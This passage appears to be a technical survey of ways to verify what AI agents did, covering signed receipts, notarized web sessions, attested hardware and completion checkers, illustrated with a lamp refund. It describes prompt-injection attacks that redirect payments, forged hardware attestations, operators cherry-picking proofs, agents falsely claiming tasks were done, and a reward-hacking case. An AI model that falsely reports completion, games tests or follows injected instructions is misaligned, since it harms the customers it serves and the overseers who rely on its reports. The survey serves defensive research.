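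AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, does call for a second signer. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to return a Checkout Receipt when it accepts or rejects an order, and the payment processor to return a signed Payment Receipt. A merchant acting alone could then falsify only one of the two receipts. But AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, so both receipts may come from the same party.

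AP2 also covers refusals, which Shoffner's server left unsigned: a merchant that rejects an order must return a receipt with an error message.

### Drafts and working systems in late 2026

The closest thing to a usable service-signed receipt comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests. Developers can already install its extension for signing receipts. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, a paid server with the extension signs its price and terms before payment, then includes a signed receipt with each successful response. The Linux Foundation reports that 40 organizations, including American Express, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, have joined the foundation behind x402, but membership doesn't require them to sign receipts.

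An x402 receipt contains the requested web address, the payer's wallet address, the payment network, the time and, optionally, a transaction reference. It doesn't include the price, which appears only in the signed offer, or a hash of the response. If a shop put its refund service behind x402, the receipt would show that the server had answered this payer successfully, but not which item it had refunded.

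AP2's receipt is more specific. It lists a status, the issuer, the time, an order number and a hash of the *Checkout Mandate*, the signed authorization for that purchase. The hash links the merchant's answer to what the user or agent approved. But AP2 defines mandates only for checkout and payment, so a refund would need a new type of mandate.

Standards for the logs are further along than standards for the receipts. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a general design for signed statements in public logs. The IETF published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. A companion document, RFC 9942, defines a portable proof that a log contains an entry, and became a standards-track document on 30 June (IETF, 2026). The RFC's term for this proof is "receipt", but the proof doesn't show that a shop made a refund.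 A standard way to query such logs is awaiting publication, according to the page for the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* group. Figuera surveyed the group's work in May and found no drafts that covered agents' tool calls.

Most other proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, and it has no formal status as a standard.

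| Proposal | Who issues what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 extension | A paid server signs a receipt for a successful response | Working software, optional |
| AP2 version 0.2 | The merchant and the payment processor issue receipts for a purchase | Published specification |
| RFC 9942 and RFC 9943 | A log proves that it contains an entry | IETF standards-track documents |
| Farley's decision receipts | A proxy signs its decision to allow or deny a call | Individual draft, expires March 2027 |
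| Crovia Seal | The issuer of an AI output signs hashes of the input and output | Individual draft, due to expire November 2026 |
| Sello | The called service signs and publishes an encrypted receipt | Paper and reference code, no adoption as of May 2026 |

Two other protocols cover neighbouring parts of a purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires businesses to sign the terms of a checkout before the customer pays. In the Machine Payments Protocol, a server returns a receipt with the resource the client paid for (MPP, *Protocol overview*). This protocol is based on *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), a September draft from Stripe and Tempo Labs.

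None of these payment protocols is built for an outside auditor, someone who is neither the payer nor the payment operator. *Cedulon* (Dogru, 2026), another draft, points out that x402 and AP2 do not by themselves give such an auditor a record to retrieve and compare with the payment system's own data.

### Why a shop might not sign

Figuera says that no services use Sello and that services currently have no reason to adopt it. A shop would have to sign and publish the receipts, while the customer would get most of the benefit. A signed receipt is also evidence against the shop if it later denies a refund. But the receipt would also protect the shop from a customer or operator who falsely claims that a refund never came.

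Figuera hopes that regulation might supply the missing incentive, since Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. But this requirement seems unlikely to help much with refunds. It takes effect only in December 2027 for the first group of high-risk uses, and a shop's refund agent may not be one of them. Zhao notes that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. An IETF working-group draft on agent identity is more specific and lists minimum audit fields. But Zhao points out that the list includes the requested action without its details, so a log with only those fields could show that an agent asked for a refund but omit the item and amount.

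A more promising approach is for payment systems to settle only transactions that have a receipt, so that services would have to issue them. The x402 extension already links receipts to payment, but the server signs after it has been paid, so it can take the money and not issue the receipt. Figuera also suggests that customers might pay more for services that issue receipts, but customers would need to know what the receipts are worth. If a service doesn't sign receipts, its customers have to rely on proofs that don't need its cooperation.

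## Notarized web sessions and secure hardware for platforms that sign nothing

Even a shop that signs no receipts sends its order page over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. TLS encrypts the page and adds a message authentication code, which the agent's browser checks. An operator could save this traffic and offer it as proof of the refund, but the saved copy would not convince anyone else.

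This is because anyone who can check such a code can also make one. The browser and the server agree on shared keys in an opening exchange called the handshake. The shop proves its identity during the handshake, but it doesn't sign the pages it sends afterwards. The operator controls the browser, so the operator has the keys too. After the session, the operator can change "Refund declined" to "Refunded", compute a new code and present a transcript that passes every check. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

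Allen and colleagues mention TLS-N, a variant of TLS in which the server signs what it sends. Each website would have to install it, so, like signed receipts, it works only if the shop cooperates.

### A notary inside the session

A web proof avoids this dependence by adding a second party to the session while it is running, so that the operator never holds the complete keys. The best-known tool for this is TLSNotary, an open-source project that dates from 2013. A research lab at the Ethereum Foundation develops it and rebuilt it in 2022. For the refund, it would work as follows:

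1. The operator's software and a notary carry out the handshake together. They use secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Each ends up with a share of the session keys.
2. The operator's software requests the order page. The notary helps to encrypt the request but can't read it, and the shop sees an ordinary connection.
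3. The encrypted page arrives. While the notary still withholds its share of the keys, the operator's software commits to the contents, which means that it fixes them with values similar to hashes.
4. The notary signs these commitments.
5. The operator shows selected parts of the page to whoever needs convincing, with a zero-knowledge proof that they match the commitments. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
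6. That person checks the notary's signature, the shop's certificate and the disclosed text.

According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the notary learns when the session took place, the number and length of the messages, and which encryption method was used. It doesn't learn the messages' contents or which website the operator visited.

Unlike a screenshot, a web proof covers the data the server sent, so it can reveal that a refund request failed even though the page reads "Refunded". If the agent reloads the order page in a notarized session, the server's reply will show whether the shop saved the refund.

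The operator can hide the login details, the customer's address and the card number, but it can also mislead by hiding too much. If the page says that the shop refunded the kettle but refused a refund for the lamp, the operator could disclose only "Refunded" and "$40", and the proof would still be valid. The person checking should therefore require the order number, item, amount, date and status, along with enough of the surrounding data to tell which item the status belongs to.

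### What a dishonest notary could do

A notary that colludes with the operator can invent the whole session, because together they hold the complete keys. The proof is therefore fully convincing only to whoever acted as notary and knows they didn't collude. Everyone else relies on the notary's honesty. Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove this dependence, since they show only that the disclosed text matches what the notary signed.

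A customer who is online while the agent works can run the notary's software and avoid trusting a third party. But a customer can usually log in and check the order instead. Web proofs are more useful to someone who has no account at the shop, such as an escrow service that pays the operator once the refund has gone through.

Another remedy is to require proofs from several independent notaries, so that the operator would have to corrupt more than one. According to TLSNotary, splitting a single notary's role among several parties is not yet practical, so the agent has to run a separate session with each notary. Repeating a session is harmless if the agent is only loading an order page, but repeating a refund request might make the shop pay more than once.

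Like a signed receipt, a notarized transcript is valid but wrong if the website serves false data, as the Ethereum Foundation warns.

### Bandwidth and a faster mode

The joint computation requires far more data than the web page itself. TLSNotary's published estimate for the operator's upload is

upload ≈ 25 MB + 10 MB per KB sent + 0.04 MB per KB received

A 1 KB request with a 100 KB response therefore needs about 39 MB of data. Each kilobyte sent adds 250 times as much data as each kilobyte received, so the tool suits a short request for an order page but not an agent that sends a long conversation to a model. In benchmarks from August 2025, TLSNotary (2025) proved a 10 KB response in about 5 seconds with a native program and 10 seconds in a browser. It supports only TLS 1.2, so it won't work with a site that accepts only version 1.3.

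TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the operator and the shop and keeps a copy. The operator then proves in zero knowledge that it holds the keys from the handshake and that the disclosed text matches the recorded traffic. This avoids the joint handshake, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the network between the notary and the shop, since an attacker who controlled it could redirect the connection to a false server. The shop also sees the notary's network address instead of the operator's, and many websites block data-centre addresses. TLSNotary recommends the slower mode for proofs about money.

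### VET: proofs for every part of an agent

Web proofs can cover replies from a model as well as from a shop. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show that an agent's output came from the model and tools its operator advertises. It assumes the operator may swap the model, alter its inputs or write the output itself.

Their system starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools, along with how to check each one. In their example, the entry for the model gives its version (a GPT-4o release from May 2024), its web address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies. A hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identifier, so an operator that replaces the model or the notary creates a different agent.

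Every model call and tool call then produces its own proof. The person checking verifies each proof and confirms that the calls fit together, for example that a price returned by one tool is the price in the next request to the model. Grigor and colleagues prove that if each part's proof withstands a set of attackers Adv, then the combined proof withstands

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

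The record withstands only the attackers that every part of it withstands. If an operator can fake the proof for one tool, strong proofs for the other parts won't make the record reliable.

### Why not prove the computation itself?

A web proof shows that a model provider sent a particular reply, but not how the provider computed it. Grigor and colleagues considered three methods that check the computation and found each unsuitable for an agent that calls a model through another company's API.

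Secure hardware can certify which program ran, and it can run large models. But the model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider would have to rebuild its service and pass the certificates on. A variant places the hardware between the operator and the provider to relay and certify their messages. The provider doesn't have to change anything, and responses take only about 1% to 20% longer. However, the hardware handles every message in readable form, including passwords and private prompts, so the researchers recommend it mainly for public data such as prices.

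Succinct cryptographic proofs don't require special hardware. A prover who has computed y = f(u) produces a short proof that the result is correct, and anyone can check the proof much faster than they could redo the calculation. A zero-knowledge version can also hide private inputs, such as the model's weights. However, making the proof takes far more work than the computation itself, and Grigor and colleagues put the ratio at 100 to 10,000. They cite a proving time of about 15 seconds for a neural network with 61,000 parameters. Allen and colleagues report about a minute for networks with 18 million parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model.

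These proofs are more practical for the ordinary code around a model. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to prove that an agent authenticated its user, loaded the registered configuration and carried out its steps in order. The programs ran in 9 to 19 milliseconds, but each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to make, roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second.

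In re-execution, several independent machines repeat the work and compare results. Repeating every call to a large model is expensive, and the results may differ even when nothing has gone wrong, because a model can word its answer differently each time and a price may change between two requests.

### What the web proofs cost in practice

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for messages of about 500 bytes with 1 KB replies. The agent resends the whole conversation each time, so later messages take longer to notarize. The table gives seconds per message.

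| Model | Direct call | Hardware relay | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The researchers say that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as direct calls. That holds for the first message with every model, but by the 32nd only Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still below three times, and Mistral 3B takes almost eight times as long. The slowdown averages about 2.3 times over a 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5.

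The agent could send 32 messages only because the researchers changed how it used TLSNotary. A single long connection took 9.8 seconds to set up and ran out of capacity after six messages, so they opened a new, larger connection for each message while the previous one was still in use. This cut the initial delay to about 1.5 seconds.

These tests ran on cloud machines with links of about 5 gigabits per second, and could take much longer over an ordinary internet connection. By the 32nd message, the agent is sending roughly 47 KB, which TLSNotary's estimate implies would require nearly 500 MB of upload. That would take about 80 seconds at 50 megabits per second, although software can send some of it in advance. Summarizing older messages would keep the requests shorter.

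The researchers also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that combines two kinds of proof. It gets public market data through a hardware relay and uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which keeps the prompts private. A proven decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the model calls. The researchers considered the extra delay acceptable for occasional trades.

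Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can still choose which outputs to reveal. The operator could run the trading agent 20 times and publish only the decision it likes, with a genuine proof. It could also present an old proof as new, because the system doesn't check freshness. In the refund case, including a fresh challenge in the notarized request would prevent that reuse. The shop wouldn't have to copy the challenge into its reply, because the proof covers both sides of the session.

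Like the Crovia Seal, a web proof of a model's reply shows only that the model wrote the reply. A web proof of the shop's response is much more useful for checking the refund.

### TessPay: holding payment until the proofs arrive

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, propose using such proofs to decide when an agent gets paid. A task would pass through these stages:

1. The user's agent turns the request into three records, or mandates: what the user wants, what the service will provide at what price, and what payment the user authorizes.
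2. A coordinator finds a service agent in a registry. The agent's entry lists the evidence it must supply, such as an order receipt.
3. The user's payment goes into escrow, held by a program on a blockchain. The service agent receives a token that limits what it may do.
4. The agent does the work. TLSNotary sessions record the coordinator's instruction, the calls to the model and the calls to outside services.
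5. A group of validators checks these records. The system combines them with the token and any hardware certificates into a Proof of Task Execution, and stores a hash of it on the blockchain.
6. If the proof meets the listed requirements, the escrow program pays the agent. If it fails or arrives too late, the user gets the money back.

The required checks depend on the size of the payment in the mandate. For payments below $10, the system may accept a simpler API receipt instead of a full web proof. Between $10 and $1,000 it requires the full proof, and above $1,000 it also requires several notaries or a hardware certificate. If an operator charges $2 to arrange a $40 refund, the $2 fee puts the task in the lowest tier, so the operator might collect the fee without a full web proof.

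TessPay is so far only a proposal. Goenka and colleagues discuss four attacks and two uses, shopping and managing investments, but report no experiments, so nobody knows how often TessPay would pay for failed work or withhold payment for completed work.

Some of its protections also seem weaker than they sound. The validators weren't present in the web session, so they can confirm that the notary's signature is valid but not that the session was real. Goenka and colleagues also suggest running the agent in secure hardware to defend against prompt injection. But an injected instruction changes what the agent reads without changing its program, so the hardware would issue a valid certificate for an agent that had followed the attacker's instructions. Goenka and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no proofs may miss partial failures, and plan to add a check on whether the result fits the request.

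### Hardware that certifies its own program

The hardware in these designs is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor or server. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine's software can't read or change a program running inside it. The environment can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestation to show that an agent's developer really ran an advertised guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages. When the guardrail starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the program. The developer then loads the private agent, whose messages all pass through the guardrail. For an input x and a response r, the hardware signs

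m = H(guardrail program) and d = H(x, r)

A user computes one hash from the published source code and the other from the conversation, then checks the signature with the hardware platform's public key. If both hashes match and the signature is valid, the published guardrail program handled that input and response. The user can check this without seeing the agent's private instructions.

The researchers tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the open-source agent OpenClaw. When they altered the guardrail's code (10 trials), the attestation (100 trials), or the response (100 trials), verification failed every time, as it should. Running inside the hardware made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost about $140 a month, 18.5 times as much as the small one (about $8) that would otherwise be enough.

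Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and an attestation can't improve that rate. A dishonest developer can study the public code and write an agent that gets around it. A flaw in the guardrail program might also let the agent bypass it from inside, since the measurement doesn't cover the agent.

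The attestation is also limited to code that runs inside the protected area. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the hardware certified the code that sent messages to that service but not the model that classified them.

### Replacing the notary with hardware

An attested program can also fetch a web page. Allen and colleagues describe *Town Crier*, an early system in which a program inside the hardware logs in to a website, retrieves a page, computes an answer from it and returns only the answer and an attestation. In the refund example, the answer could be whether the order shows exactly one refund, of $40 for the lamp. The operator can't forge the page because the hardware holds the session keys.

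This method is much faster than the joint handshake. The payment app Peer cut the time for its checks from about 30 seconds to under one second by moving from web proofs to Nitro Enclaves in 2026, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). TLSNotary says it isn't neutral and would have preferred Peer to keep web proofs. It objects that users must now trust the chip and its maker to protect private data that cryptography used to protect.

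### Physical attacks on the hardware

That trust is hardest to justify when the operator owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on secure hardware from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with physical access to the machine can extract the secret keys that sign attestations. With those keys, the attacker can produce valid attestations for programs that never ran in the protected area, including AI workloads that are supposed to run on protected Nvidia chips. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came weeks after two others and worked on some fully updated machines.

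The researchers also forged an Intel attestation with a meaningless program measurement, and it passed verification at the highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. A user could not detect a forgery that had the right measurement. Intel and AMD say that their designs don't cover physical attacks, and SC Media reported that neither plans a fix. Allen and colleagues explain that chipmakers had given up some physical protection so that newer server chips could secure much more memory.

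An operator that keeps the machine in its own office has the access and a motive to cheat, so an attestation from that machine is weak evidence for anyone paying the operator. The payer also needs to know where the machine is and who guards it. Flashbots, which runs services on this kind of hardware, is working on a combined proof in which the chipmaker vouches for the processor and the data-centre operator vouches for the machine. The payer must then trust both companies. Allen and colleagues add that the technology would not stop a manufacturer from secretly issuing valid attestations for false hardware.

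### Proving the lamp refund

Suppose the operator discloses enough of a notarized order page to show a $40 refund for the lamp. If the notary is honest, this proves that the shop reported the refund. Like a signed receipt, it doesn't prove that the customer had asked to return the lamp and not the kettle, that the money reached their card, or that the agent did nothing else.

An attestation of the agent's software could show that the operator ran the version that checks a customer's identity before requesting a refund, but not that the refund was for the right item. If the model mistakenly gives that program the kettle's item number, the program will refund the kettle and the attestation will still be valid.

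The two methods are stronger together. An attested program could take the customer's signed request, fetch the order page and compare the order, item and amount in both. The customer would then rely on the hardware, the shop's data and the comparison rule, which someone would still have to write.

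## From valid receipts to a finished task

Suppose the customer asks for a $40 refund for the lamp, but the agent asks the shop to refund the whole order. The shop pays back $120 and signs a receipt for that amount. The signature is valid and the amount is accurate, but the task has failed. The receipt can't show the failure because it records what the shop did, and the shop never saw what the customer asked for.

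To catch the mistake, a program has to compare the receipt with a list of what completion requires, like the list a state check uses. Here the list would require exactly one new refund of $40 for the lamp, to the original card. If the task also required a return label, the label would need its own entry and its own evidence.

Someone should write the list before the agent starts. An operator that writes it afterwards can make it match whatever happened. For example, "refund the order" would fit the $120 receipt. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did in early versions of the Universal Verifier, where one model both wrote and scored the criteria.

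### Evidence-Carrying Termination

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), a program that decides whether an agent may declare its task complete. It works from three records:

- The *trusted requirements* list the answers the task must supply. For each answer, they give the subject and dates it must cover, the number of receipts it needs and the calculations allowed. The agent can't write or change them during the run.
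- The *ledger* holds a receipt for every tool call, with hashes of the request and response, whether the call succeeded, and what the returned value refers to.
- The *certificate* comes from the agent. Each claim in it names a required answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.

The program then makes these checks:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this ledger.
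2. Every required answer is present.
3. Every cited receipt exists, and the call behind it succeeded.
4. The receipts cover the right subject and dates, and there are as many as required.
5. The requirements allow the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation from the recorded values gives the value the agent claimed, within a set tolerance.

If every check passes, the program returns "complete". Otherwise it returns "continue" with the reason, so the agent can look for the missing evidence.

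For the refund, the required answer could be the amount refunded on this order since the customer's request. The agent looks up the order's refund total before it acts ($0) and again afterwards ($40). In its certificate, the agent claims $40, cites both lookups and names subtraction as the calculation. The program computes 40 − 0 = 40 and returns "complete". The table shows how the program would handle some failures.

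| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent says "done" but certifies no amount | Continue: a required answer is missing |
| The agent looked up a different order | Continue: wrong subject |
| The agent cites a lookup from last week | Continue: wrong date |
| The shop's reply arrived normally but contained an error | Continue: the call failed |
| The shop refunded $120 and the agent claims $40 | Continue: the calculation gives $120 |
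| The shop refunded $120 and the agent claims $120 | Complete |

The last verdict is wrong for this customer. Liu designed ECT for questions whose answers nobody knows in advance, such as a total or a ranking, so its requirements specify the evidence for a value but not the value itself. To use it for refunds, the shop would have to require the amount to equal $40. It would also have to narrow the subject from the order to the lamp, or a $40 refund for the kettle would pass.

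Liu calls the formal guarantee *relative soundness*. If the program returns "complete" for a certificate, given the ledger and the requirements, then every required answer is present, every cited receipt is valid and covers the right subject and dates, and an allowed calculation reproduces every certified value. The guarantee assumes that the requirements include everything needed for completion and that the software building the ledger records the calls faithfully.

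The result follows from the six checks, so its practical value depends on whether the two assumptions hold. The $120 case violates the assumption about R. An operator that invents ledger entries violates the assumption about E, because the ledger's hashes, unlike signatures from the shop, don't show who wrote an entry.

Liu tested ECT on synthetic data in two ways. For the static test, Liu introduced eight faults into each of 36 tasks, giving 288 cases in which the agent should not stop. In the live test, agents worked on new tasks from two starting points, one with all the evidence in place and one with some evidence missing that the agent could still obtain. The main analysis covers 66 runs from each starting point for each method.

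| Method | Faulty cases accepted (of 288) | Correct cases not accepted (of 36) | Live runs stopped too early (of 66) | Live runs completed with evidence (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping check from an existing agent program | 252 | 0 | 47 | 84 |
| The same check with its full controller | – | – | 40 | 92 |
| Language model reading the whole record | 56 | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 |

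As Liu acknowledges, the static score is less impressive than it looks because the faults closely match the checks. The existing stopping check is also a weak baseline, since it accepted exactly as many faulty cases as a rule that accepted whenever the agent reported "done". The language model is a stronger baseline, but it accepted 56 faulty cases and failed to accept half of the correct ones.

The live test is better evidence because ECT prevented early stops without reducing the number of completed tasks. On three types of fault new to this test, ECT stopped none of 18 runs too early, while the existing check and its controller stopped 6 too early. ECT added an average of 0.9 decision steps, about 4,700 tokens, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run compared with that controller.

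### Permission, execution and completion

ECT would detect a wrong refund only after the shop had paid it. *TraceGrant*, a system from Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, also checks each action beforehand. It treats permission, execution and completion as separate questions:

1. *Permission.* Before the agent reads any outside material, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, and ordinary code checks the contract for consistency. The contract lists the allowed actions and their limits, the required steps, where each important value may come from, and what must be true after each action. When the agent proposes an action that fits, the system issues a single-use permit for that exact call.
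2. *Execution.* After the call, code checks that the tool and its inputs matched the permit, that the call succeeded, and that it had the required result. Only then does the system write a receipt.
3. *Completion.* A final check accepts the agent's claim of success only if every required step has valid support or the contract waives it.

With a correct contract, the request for a $120 refund would never reach the shop. If the agent issued the right refund but left out the return label, the refund would have a receipt, but the task would remain open. Because TraceGrant writes these receipts itself, they are useful mainly to the operator, like Basu's tool receipts.

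The main experiments tested resistance to prompt injection. In 949 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, an unprotected agent did what the attacker wanted 9.6% of the time. With TraceGrant, the agent never did, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 85.3% to 80.7%. Of the six other defences, FIDES came closest on security, with 0.4% of attacks succeeding, but the agent completed only 56.9% of ordinary tasks with it. In 400 cases from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, TraceGrant reduced the attack success rate from 85% to zero, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 84.0% to 80.5%.

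In a separate test of false completion claims, Liao and colleagues built 126 cases from 21 tasks. Some cases were normal, and others had a failed call, changed inputs, a missing result or an unfinished step. The full system accepted no false claims. When it counted a step as done as soon as it had sent the call, it accepted 58.2% of the false claims. Without the final check, it accepted all of them, even though it still detected every failed action. As with ECT, the researchers inserted faults that the checks were designed to detect, so the full system may accept false claims when other kinds of failure occur. It also completed only 79.3% of the normal cases.

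The remaining weakness is in the contract's terms and the data it relies on. The researchers tested 100 high-risk cases in which the attacker knew the full design, and two attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number and amount. The contract allowed the agent to take both from the bill, so TraceGrant permitted the payment and wrote a correct receipt for it. In the other, a landlord's notice contained the attacker's account number. The contract covered the new rent amount but not the recipient, which the agent changed.

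The omission in the rent contract is notable because the contracts had done well in an earlier check. Human annotators had written reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks. None of the model's contracts allowed more than its reference did, and five were too strict. The rent case suggests that people can overlook the same field as the model, in which case their agreement doesn't show that the list of fields is complete.

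With TraceGrant, AgentDojo runs took about a third longer (30.2 seconds on average, up from 22.9) and used 37% more tokens. Agent Security Bench runs took 41% longer and used 25% more tokens.

### Signatures on the wrong requirements

In some systems, one agent reads the customer's message and writes instructions, others work on parts of the task, and another combines the results. If the first agent shortens "refund only the lamp" to "refund the order" and signs the instructions, every later agent will find a valid signature and work towards a $120 refund.

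In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of error occurs, using 48 synthetic tasks about access rights, payments and supplier contracts, each with two mandatory requirements. The first agent had to copy each requirement word for word and add a condition that a program could test. Code then sealed the list, and a program checked the final decision against every condition. The seal was an authentication code in the original runs, and a later replay with public-key signatures gave the same verdicts.

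The table gives the share of runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in which the system went ahead with a decision that broke one of the customer's requirements.

| Condition | Structured list, no check | Unsealed list, program check | Sealed list, program check | Sealed list with correct requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Someone alters the list in transit | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
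| Someone adds a false instruction to the request | 79.2% | 41.7% | 37.5% | – |

Sealing stopped changes in transit, as it should, but the system then refused to act in nearly every run. With no attack, the seal made no difference. The program check cut bad decisions from 56.2% to 14.6%, mostly because the system refused more often to act, since it made no more correct decisions than before. When the researchers supplied the correct requirements, no bad decision got through, so the remaining 14.6% came from mistakes in the model's lists of requirements. These lists contained 85% of the true requirements, and about 30% of their entries were wrong, usually because the model had marked a preference as mandatory.

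Adding one line to the request was enough to exploit this. In tests with two other models, the line raised the share of bad decisions under a sealed list from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In all these runs, the list was already wrong when the code sealed it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the program with a language-model checker that read the same list and the same decision. Of 61 decisions by Qwen3-8B that broke a requirement, the program caught 78.7% and the language-model checker caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the language-model checker's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the program's. The other two models made only 4 and 11 bad decisions in this comparison, too few to show a difference. The program applies each condition exactly, so it must have missed the other 21% because requirements were missing from the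 list or wrong. A more accurate checker would miss those decisions too if it saw only that list.

Exact checking can do harm when the list is less reliable than the agent. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 1 of 36 runs with an ordinary structured list and in 4 of 36 with a sealed and checked one. For gemma-4-12b, the figures were 3 and 6. The numbers are small, but the extra failures probably occurred because the program made the agents follow requirements that the model had copied incorrectly.

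The researchers then designed a check to run before sealing. It refuses to seal a list that leaves out any sentence in the request containing a word such as "must" or "only". On the recorded runs, it blocked every bad decision caused by the added line. It also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. In most of those cases, the system would have failed or made a bad decision anyway. Only 4 of Qwen3-8B's 22 refusals stopped a correct decision. The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because the researchers took some of the check's word lists from the same attack templates, and an attacker could phrase the line differently.

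Formal mathematics has the same gap between a valid check and the intended task. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a program called the kernel checks that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement matches the problem someone meant to solve. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems and their variants and found 398 defects that a program could confirm, such as contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof as separate criteria. People can often review the statement even when the proof is too long to read. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), the main statements and the definitions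 they need take up 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a Lean statement matches the one in a paper. The model can misjudge the match, but its mistake can't make an unproved result count as proved.

### Where a grader is still needed

A customer might write "please refund the one that arrived broken" and attach a photograph. To turn this into conditions that can be checked, someone has to work out that the customer means a lamp, look up its price and decide whether the customer also expects a return label. A language model can do this for thousands of requests a day, but any mistakes it makes become part of the standard used in every later check.

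The shop can reduce this risk by asking the customer to confirm the intended result before the agent acts: "Refund $40 for the lamp to your original card?" Chen and colleagues recommend this for actions that are hard to reverse, though they didn't test it. A customer can check one sentence more easily than a signed record. Confirmation is less practical for a long task with dozens of conditions, because people may approve them without reading.

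Developers also need a grader for qualities that no database field records, such as whether the agent's reply was clear and polite. They usually give the grader a list of criteria, called a rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that compared a weak grader with a panel of stronger models. On medical rubrics, the weak grader had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. When the weak grader supplied the rewards for training on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that it had wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%.

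A stronger grader did not show this growth, but the rubric was still a problem. When other graders compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. A refund rubric that rewarded apologies could similarly produce an agent that apologizes at length, even if the grader counted the apologies accurately.

### Evidence that others can replay

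A language model can also help check a task without deciding whether it succeeded. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among six model roles. One extracts the agent's claims, and another writes the acceptance requirements from the task alone. A critic looks for results that would meet the requirements but fail the task, or the reverse. The other three propose a test for each requirement, run it and review the evidence. Ordinary code then works out the verdict.

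If a requirement concerns the finished result, the code does not accept the agent's log as sufficient evidence, and someone has to inspect the files or run the program. A test that crashes counts neither for nor against the agent. The system saves each test with its result, so another person can run it again and dispute the verdict.

In one case, an agent wrote a program to find the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. The task required the eigenvector v and eigenvalue λ of a matrix A to satisfy Av = λv within a small tolerance. The program passed the benchmark's official tests. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a 2 × 2 matrix for which rounding error made the returned values fail this requirement. Sun and colleagues describe the program as reward hacking, but it could also be an ordinary numerical bug that the official tests were too narrow to find. In either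 case, anyone can reproduce the failure by running the program on that matrix.

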